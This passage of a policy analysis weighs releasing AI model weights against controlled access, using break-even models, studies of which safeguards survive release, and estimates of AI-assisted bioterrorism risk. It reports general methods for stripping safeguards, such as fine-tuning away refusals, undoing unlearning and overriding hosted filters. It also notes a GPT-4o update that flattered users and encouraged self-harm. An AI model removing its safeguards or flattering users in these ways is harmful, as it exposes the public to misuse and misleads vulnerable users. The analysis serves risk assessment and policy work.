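The simple version of Commey's model lets a reader calculate by hand the speed of adversary substitution above which release beats control. It assumes that harm rises in proportion to adversaries' capability and falls in proportion to defenders' capability. Two constants convert capability into harm, and setting both to 1 means that a unit of adversary capability causes as much harm as a unit of defender capability prevents. The other inputs are Commey's baseline values, which Commey chose for illustration and for a more complicated version of the model. Their units are arbitrary, so only their relative sizes matter.

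With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, a group that finds a substitute at rate λ holds it for λ / (λ + 0.35) of the discounted future. That is 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. Sophisticated adversaries gain 1.10 from the model, and release gives it to them for the remaining 27% of the time, which costs about 0.30 a year. The other effects of publishing weights with safeguards, compared with controlled access, follow in the same way:

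| Effect of release | Value per year |
|---|---|
| More protection from defenders | +0.61 |
| Other benefits, such as privacy and competition | +0.26 |
| More harm from sophisticated adversaries | −0.30 |
| More harm from opportunistic adversaries | −0.21 |
| Loss from being unable to recall the weights | −0.13 |
| **Total** | **+0.23** |

Leaving out sophisticated adversaries, release is ahead by 0.52 a year. It therefore wins as long as the harm it adds through them is smaller than that:

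**1.10 × 0.35 / (λ + 0.35) < 0.52**

This holds when λ is above about 0.39 a year, so release is the better choice if sophisticated adversaries would otherwise find a substitute within about 2.6 years on average. Commey's baseline of 1.05 years is well below that limit.

The other inputs have reversal points too. The table gives the value at which control overtakes release when everything else stays at the baseline.

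| Input | Baseline | Control wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | above 2.6 years |
| Average wait for defenders | 1.43 years | below about 4.6 months |
| Opportunistic misuse without safeguards | 0.62 | above 1.28 |
| Share of that misuse that safeguards deter | 62% | below 26% |
| Extra protection from having many defenders take part | 0.55 | below 0.25 |
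| Harm per unit of adversary capability, if defenders prevent 1 per unit | 1 | above 1.76 |
| One-time loss from being unable to recall the weights | 0.38 | above 1.02 |

Several of these are easy to imagine. Opportunistic misuse only has to about double, which could happen if a model lets amateurs do what once took experts. In the 1.28 figure, misuse under controlled access stays at 4% of the public level and so rises with it; if it stays at its baseline amount instead, controlled access is better above 1.21. Release is better only if the safeguards deter at least a quarter of opportunists, but anyone can download a copy that someone else has stripped of its refusals. The largest benefit of release, the protection defenders provide, rests heavily on the assumption that many independent defenders achieve things that a few selected ones cannot. If the independent defenders add nothing extra,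 release is better only if adversaries would find a substitute in under four months.

The model also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, which Commey lists as a limitation. The assumption suits theft, but it fits poorly when the substitute is another open model, because a rival's release reaches spies, software maintainers and petty criminals on the same day. Publishing first then makes a difference only until the rival publishes. Every effect in the calculation shrinks in the same proportion, including, if the rival's copies are just as permanent, the loss from being unable to recall the weights.

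In that case, how soon the rival publishes affects how much is at stake, but not whether release is better. With Commey's baseline values, release is better by 0.12 a year until the rival publishes, unless opportunistic misuse is above about 0.98, in which case control is better. If the rival takes four months on average, one developer's decision matters about a tenth as much as it would if no rival ever published. A short lag is therefore a good reason to worry less about a single release, but it does little to justify a policy of open release.

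### A head start for defenders

The defender-first window gives selected defenders time to protect their systems before the developer publishes the weights with safeguards. AISI similarly describes the existing lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models.

The head start helps only if defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. In Commey's baseline, selected defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. At the baseline rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, Commey's formula gives a defender an 18% chance of finishing in time with a one-month window and 42% with a three-month window. Even with an unlimited window, the chance is only 72%, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. If they needed only four months on average, it would be 45%.

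Defenders who are slow to install fixes gain very little from early access. In another of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps. As Commey recommends, a developer that offers defenders early access should therefore decide when to publish based on how many systems they have protected, rather than on a fixed date.

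In the full version of the model, harm grows faster as the gap between adversaries and defenders widens. At the baseline, the defender-first window scores best at −1.067, followed by safeguarded open weights at −1.112, permanent controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. The top two scores are much closer to each other than either is to the score for controlled access. The best window is 1.72 years long, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allows.

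### How the ranking changes with the inputs

Across all 2,048 combinations of inputs that Commey tested, safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The inputs are illustrative, so these shares are not probabilities. With wider input ranges, safeguarded open weights led controlled access by only about one percentage point. With narrower ranges, minimally restricted weights were best in 0.5% of cases.

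The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them its lead was less than 0.01, which is close to a tie. Commey also varied the everyday benefits of open weights over controlled access, but never down to zero in the main set of combinations, which gives release a built-in advantage. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the smallest benefits and in 6.5% in the quarter with the largest.

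Comparing the inputs is more useful than looking at the overall shares. Opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference than how quickly sophisticated adversaries could find a substitute, although arguments about withholding tend to focus on how soon a hostile state would get an equivalent model anyway. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse was lowest and in 38.2% where it was highest. It was best in 12.9% of cases in the quarter of combinations where sophisticated adversaries were fastest to find a substitute, relative to defenders, and in 25.3% in the quarter where they were slowest. According to Commey, nobody has measured how many attackers only easy public access would enable, or how much harm they would do.

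## Which safeguards survive release

In Commey's model, release is better than controlled access only if safeguards on the published weights still deter at least a quarter of casual misusers. Their ability to do so depends on where each safeguard is applied. *Position* (2026) argues that limiting what a model can do is a separate goal from aligning it with human values. It places these limits at three levels: the data a model learns from, the training that shapes its weights, and the system around the finished model.

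Developers lose control of system-level safeguards when they release a model's weights. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that they can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down. Tse and colleagues think filters are still worth publishing alongside the weights, even though users can switch them off, because filters prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give companies that build on the model a starting point.

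Refusal training remains in the released weights, but it is fragile. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will therefore underestimate what attackers can get from it, and by more with each larger model.

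### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how capable an attacker could make it in biology and hacking. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers played an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made a version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused requests and kept its general ability. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in one of the two fields.

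They compared the results with those of three open models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get by defeating a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. The extra training made little difference in hacking, where no version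 of gpt-oss did better than o3. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because the model was below the High level even when deliberately misused, and other open models were nearly as capable. This conclusion didn't depend on any safeguard surviving release, because OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove them all.

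The researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might do better. The bigger problem is that the argument applies only to models as weak as gpt-oss. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released the month before gpt-oss, as High capability in biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A developer of an open model with that ability would have to show that some safeguard survives release, or that the benefits justify release without one. Pointing to other open models of similar ability would not be enough, and OpenAI's researchers warn developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

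Few developers have published a comparable test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported retraining it for harm as a test before release. Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widening access, and publishing the weights last.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it and cannot reveal it. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biosecurity text and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Its researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general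 ability, so the cut had made little difference.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much better results with filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Their software flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

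The filtered models knew much less about the biology used as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and were just as good at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One likely reason is that later training tends to hide knowledge rather than delete it, so a little more training can bring it back.

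There are several reasons for caution about this result:

- **Cost to an attacker.** O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more cheaply. Casper and colleagues put the cost of such an attack at perhaps tens of dollars. Good training material may be harder to get, as the harmless stand-in dataset alone cost over $200,000 to make. But only one group has to pay for it if that group then shares the altered model.
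- **Information supplied by the user.** A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information could also read it without the model. Casper and colleagues note that experts search better than novices, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large ones.
- **Size.** Ergo has about 160 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment. A larger model might need stricter filtering, or might work out dangerous facts from harmless text.

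Filtering had a more modest effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This lowered the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities.

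Filtering still has the best record of any safeguard that developers can publish with a model. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls it "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release."

### Why hacking is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. It seems to work poorly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. They leave open whether filtering can work when a dangerous ability is closely tied to a useful one, as hacking into computers is to defending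 them.

There is reason to doubt that filtering the training data would work for hacking. A model probably learns to find flaws in software largely from the same code and bug reports that teach it to write and repair software. Removing them would make it worse at programming, which is one of the main things people want from these models. Most of gpt-oss's failures on the hacking tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. A developer that fixes those weaknesses for ordinary customers also makes the model better at hacking, without adding any text about hacking. Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3, which Tse and colleagues cite, describes the model's cyber capabilities as "emergent."

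### Making weights resist retraining

Researchers have also tried to protect models after training, using *tamper-resistant* training to make a model hard to retrain for harm and *unlearning* to remove particular knowledge. Developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps when other teams attacked them. Methods that lasted longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning has tended to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

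This record is also a reason to discount the 10,000-step figure from the filtering experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks. Their comparison between methods is more reliable, since they attacked the rival safeguards too.

The methods can complement each other. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The resulting model resisted answering dangerous questions even when the prompt contained the answer, which filtering alone could not achieve. But none of their models withstood a combination of attacks. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so these methods can at most increase the resources needed to do it.

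### Separating the dangerous knowledge

Filtering training data takes knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. A developer could publish the model without those modules and keep the complete version on its servers for approved users, such as vaccine researchers.

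In their experiments, one model trained this way behaved roughly like several models, each trained with a different category of dangerous data filtered out. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, so the largest was less than 1/200 the size of Ergo. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which says it has not tried the method at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, which is the same difficulty that filtering has with hacking.

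AE Studio (2026), which did the research with Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the method in July as a promising way to make open models safer. AE Studio has an obvious interest in publicising this, and the evidence so far supports calling the method promising but nothing stronger.

### What a surviving safeguard is worth

In the break-even formula, a safeguard lowers m, the added chance of catastrophic misuse. If it prevents a share s of the misuse that release would otherwise add, the largest acceptable rise, measured before the safeguard, becomes

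**(B + cC + aA) / (M × (1 − s))**

If a safeguard halves the added misuse, a developer can therefore tolerate a model that would add twice as much risk without the safeguard. In the earlier example, release broke even when it added 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of an attack killing 10 million people and cut the chance of a lasting concentration of power by 0.02 points. With that safeguard, release breaks even for a model that would otherwise add 1 point a year. A safeguard that prevents 90% of the added misuse raises this limit tenfold, but one that prevents 10% raises it by only about 11%.

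The share of added misuse that a safeguard prevents is easy to overestimate. Suppose a filter would prevent 90% of added misuse, but there is an even chance that someone immediately circulates a copy with the missing knowledge restored. The expected reduction is 45%, which raises the limit by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 10 for a full 90% reduction. If the filter instead works perfectly for the first of the four years in the example and then fails completely, it prevents a quarter of the added misuse and raises the limit by a third.

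Filtering can also reduce the benefits of release. The loss is probably small in biology, because most users never need the missing knowledge and a model that knows little virology can still make people less dependent on closed developers. It would be larger in computer security, where a filter strong enough to stop attackers would probably also weaken the model for defenders.

### Closed safeguards fail too

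How much misuse a release adds also depends on how well the safeguards on hosted models work. Tse and colleagues note that customers have been able to override these safeguards through fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say developers are distributing models that have dangerous biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards that people can consistently get around.

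A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can respond to problems found after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss in the same way. People were downloading the larger version more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

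Suppose a model with no safeguards would raise the annual chance of a catastrophic attack by 1 percentage point. The table shows how much of that rise would come from releasing the weights, depending on how well each set of safeguards works. The figures are invented.

| Misuse that hosted safeguards stop | Added by publication if no safeguards survive | Added if surviving safeguards stop half |
|---|---|---|
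| 95% | 0.95 points | 0.45 points |
| 80% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 0 |

The right-hand column assumes that only the published version has the surviving safeguard, as with a withheld module. If the developer filtered the training data for both versions, misuse of the hosted model falls by half too. Publication then adds 0.4 points in the middle row (0.5 minus 0.1). The zero in the bottom row is also optimistic, because the hosted service usually stays open after publication, so an attacker who fails with one version can try the other.

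OpenAI compared gpt-oss on biology with a version of o3 that never refused. This amounts to assuming that hosted safeguards stop nothing, which is the assumption most favorable to releasing the weights. It mattered little for gpt-oss because o3 was below the High level even without safeguards, but for a more dangerous model it could hide most of the risk added by release.

Weak hosted safeguards do not necessarily justify publishing the weights, either. If they stop only half of misuse, publication adds less, but the hosted service already adds 0.5 points a year. The developer could reduce that by improving its safeguards or limiting the model to vetted users, options it loses once it publishes the weights.

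## The probability of biological catastrophe

The worked examples so far used invented attack risks. Researchers have published estimates of the real risks for biology, but nearly all of them cover what happens once AI becomes good at biology, whether its weights are open or closed. Only one covers what happens when developers publish the weights of such models, which is the figure the break-even calculation requires.

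### What experts forecast

The largest survey of experts on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute also asked for forecasts that assumed AI had reached various abilities. If AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

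That assumption already holds. The median respondent thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study that surveyed them, reports that language models had passed it by the time of publication. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a risk of 1.5% a year.

A later survey suggests that people do not take such estimates literally. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts for the probability of much the same event after AI had passed the test, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The two groups differed, and the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. But if passing the test had made an epidemic five times as likely, the second group should have given a much higher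 figure. The test was probably a poorer guide to danger than the first group assumed.

In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models had to keep their weights closed, developers protected the models against tricks that get around refusals, and major economies made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. The fall of 0.85 points reflects all these measures together, and the published medians do not show how much of it closed weights would achieve alone.

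The survey also does not specify the size of the epidemic. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the epidemic is as deadly as COVID-19, which killed around 30 million, the same rise adds 360,000.

### A model of the lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance and death toll of epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups who make a virus. It multiplies the number of people at various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be caught or stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, about 20%, and by the number of deaths. Righetti drew these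 inputs from past attacks, rare events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

The AI scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, that it helps them produce attack plans that experts consider satisfactory, and that nobody introduces new protections. Under these assumptions, the number of people capable of an attack grows from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance rises proportionally less because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with laboratory PhDs.

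In Righetti's model, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with records of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Righetti's estimate would be 50,000 deaths a year if AI also helped attackers find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic.

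Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. The 14,000 is the median of the simulated results, so it understates the average, which the break-even calculation needs. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities that vary by large multiples, the average is about four times the median. AI would then add roughly 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. The worked example, with its invented 0.5-point rise and 10 million deaths, also gave 50,000.

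The model leaves out attacks by states and attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person, so its total is too low as an estimate of all biological misuse. But it also assumes no new protections, which raises the total.

### The estimate for open weights

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates that if developers released the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people would die each year on average. This is relative to a world where nobody releases such models and closed models have high-quality safeguards.

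The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is higher than its stated inputs imply. Greenblatt takes the 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and says that open weights would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1 percentage points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take either a rise of about 0.33 points, which is more than "somewhat" above 0.1, or, at 0.1 points, an average toll of 100 million.

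Rare but much deadlier pandemics could close the gap. Greenblatt points out that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total, and that a widely reported attack might inspire others. If release also added a one in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 700 million people, that would account for the missing 70,000 deaths in the yearly average. But Greenblatt does not show such a calculation, so only 30,000 of the deaths follow from the stated inputs, and the rest depend on a judgment about the worst cases.

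An earlier forecasting tournament gives some support for that judgment. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030 at 0.25%, and the median expert put it at 1.22%. Over about eight years, and counting only 80 million deaths per event, that is roughly 25,000 expected deaths a year for the superforecasters and 120,000 for the experts. These figures cover all risk from engineered pathogens, including risk that would exist without AI. They show that both groups expect many of the deaths to come from events worse than COVID-19. They also show that well-informed groups can differ by a factor of five even on a question that isn't about open weights.

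A commenter on Greenblatt's post checked the figure differently, by comparing it with past epidemics. The average share of humanity killed by epidemics each year since 1900 would equal 2.36 million people today, so another 100,000 deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%. That makes the figure look modest, but the history of natural epidemics is weak evidence about deliberate ones.

Greenblatt compares releasing all such models with releasing none, so the comparison suits a rule for all developers better than a decision about one model. If a rival would publish an equivalent model four months later, a single release would add about 33,000 deaths in total. Greenblatt thinks releasing models at this level may still do more good than harm, because open weights help reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

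| Estimate | Event | Annual chance | Added deaths a year | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% to 1.5% | Not estimated | AI matches top virologists on a test |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 1.25% to 0.4% | Not estimated | Closed weights, stronger safeguards and DNA-order screening together |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 | AI teaches laboratory skills and attack planning |
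| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 | Same |
| Greenblatt | Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 points | 100,000 | Developers publish weights of dangerous models |

A developer using one of the general estimates has to work out how much of the rise in probability would come from publishing its weights. If hosted safeguards stop 80% of misuse, publication removes all of those safeguards, and no comparable open model exists, then publication accounts for 80% of the rise Righetti estimates, or about 0.7 percentage points.

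If release adds four years of risk and a lasting concentration of power is as bad as 1 billion deaths, as assumed earlier, release would have to cut the chance of concentration by 0.04 percentage points to offset Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year. For Righetti's figure of 12,000, the required cut would be about 0.005 points, even if publication caused the whole rise.

### What happened when novices tried

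The first experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology assessed written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which 45 participants planned a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The plans of those with the model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no significant difference in a similar study of GPT-4 with 100 participants.

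In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to work alone in a laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods.

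Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into capable virologists, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect that could still matter. The statistical range for the main result extends to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. That would be a success rate of about 17%, 11 points higher than without AI, which is about the gain assumed in Righetti's scenario. However, the study's tasks stopped short of making influenza virus.

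Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who dispute the reassuring interpretation, examined why participants failed in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the task with the most planning. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials. According to the new analysis, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% probably overstates how easy the hands-on part is, because people who plan well may also be better in the laboratory. But the analysis suggests that a better model would have helped.

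Laboratory skill may also be less of an obstacle than people think. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic techniques in weeks or months, while expert judgment takes years, and that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basics. That is plausible for someone with a teacher, but only about 6% of people in the trial completed the core tasks after eight weeks without one.

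The gains are larger on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Anthropic gave people up to two days to plan how to obtain biological weapons. Those using its Claude 4 models without the usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those with the internet, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic ran this test on its own product, and obtaining a weapon takes much more than a plan.

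The trial's results will also become outdated. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, as Righetti, one of its researchers, notes in an article for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Open models trail closed ones by months on general ability, so people can probably now download models more capable than those the novices used, although nobody has measured the lag in biology. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using models from 2026.

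Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. A few months of extra risk may be tolerable for a hosted model, but Righetti notes that this reasoning fails for an irreversible release. The developer of an open model would need the trial results before releasing the weights. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model, but it took a four-person team more than a year.

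### How the trial changed the forecasts

Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict the trial's result before revealing it. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists overestimated the most and superforecasters the least. Forecasters as a group thus expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, and to help real people far more than it did.

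Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. These forecasts cover laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so the part that AI misuse could increase is smaller.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a worse trial result would mean. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7%. That 20-point gain adds only 0.4 to 0.5 points to the risk from all human causes, whereas in Righetti's model a 10-point gain among science graduates adds 0.85 points from lone attackers alone. The tasks differ, and the forecasters may doubt that novices who can make a virus would want to use it. Using the forecasters' lower figure would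 roughly halve the rise in the chance of an epidemic in the misuse term.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that even a small increase in the number of capable attackers is dangerous if defenders cannot respond in time. He worries that capable models could help people use widely available materials to turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence takes years even in the best case, as it did with the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. In the same statement, he opposes a ban on open weights and asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models.

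The argument depends on what limits attackers and defenders. If a lone attacker mainly lacks knowledge, a published model supplies it. A vaccine developer mostly lacks time, factories and results from human trials, and a model speeds up only the design. Vaccine developers are also few and easy to identify, so giving vetted developers access to a model can provide most of the defensive benefit in biology without releasing its weights.

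In Commey's illustrative model, removing the protection that defenders gain from the weights changes release from 0.23 a year better than controlled access to 0.38 a year worse.

Sceptics reply that attackers have a poor record. Righetti agrees that biological attacks have been very rare, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* emphasises that access to knowledge is only one of many things an attack requires. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, described the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk as relatively limited, according to a Greek summary on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. The analysis presents models trained directly on genetic data, which can design viruses that do not exist in nature, as a greater concern.

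The poor record is a good reason for a low baseline, such as Righetti's 0.15%. The record is less useful for predicting the effect of AI, because it reflects a time when few people had the skills. In Righetti's model, the danger comes mostly from the roughly 900,000 people who would gain the skills through AI, and history does not show how they would behave. The model assumes that only about six in 100 million science graduates would try in a given year, so even a tiny share of these people matters.

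### Screening and detection

An attacker with a downloaded model still has to obtain materials, avoid the police and start an outbreak that spreads. Defences against these steps work equally well whether the model is open or closed, so strengthening them lowers the added risk from releasing the weights even if attackers remove every safeguard built into the model.

Righetti assumes that about a third of would-be attackers with ordinary science degrees would be caught or stopped. If better detection raised that share to two-thirds, the risk from this group would halve. Faster detection of an outbreak would also reduce deaths, though the model does not treat this effect separately.

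Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that help with advanced weapons research. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk from open models by a half to two-thirds. Applied to the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, that cut alone would leave 33,000 to 50,000.

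The United States moved towards such screening on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers who check customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which reports on an article in *Science*. The policy will be phased in over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by about October 2027. Endy called the move from voluntary to enforced screening real progress, but questioned whether the agency responsible would get the money to do the work.

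The policy is much narrower than the screening in the 2025 survey. It covers only federally funded researchers in the United States, not private buyers, and does not force owners of existing machines to replace them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter dangerous organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the system to everyone using existing legislative text. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and expects that suppliers abroad may adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

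The survey's 0.4% estimate assumed closed weights and universal screening in the major economies. Neither condition holds at the end of 2026, so the estimate does not describe the present risk. A developer worried about biological misuse could reasonably wait for progress on screening before publishing its most capable models, and the phase-in gives it a definite date to wait for. However, only a law covering private buyers would stop an amateur from ordering elsewhere.

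## Cyberattack, where defenders gain from access too

A model that finds flaws in a web browser helps criminals break into people's computers, but it also helps the browser's maker fix those flaws before anyone exploits them. Publishing the weights of such a model could therefore raise or lower the total harm, and security experts disagree about which.

A *patch*, or correction to the software, may take only hours to write, but it doesn't protect users until they install it. Microsoft published a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, malicious software called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England that had not installed the patch.

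In the break-even inequality, ordinary cybercrime such as fraud and extortion reduces B, the net everyday benefit of release. An attack that killed huge numbers of people, perhaps by cutting off power or water for weeks, would count toward the misuse term instead. Nearly all the published evidence is about ordinary crime.

### What open models can do

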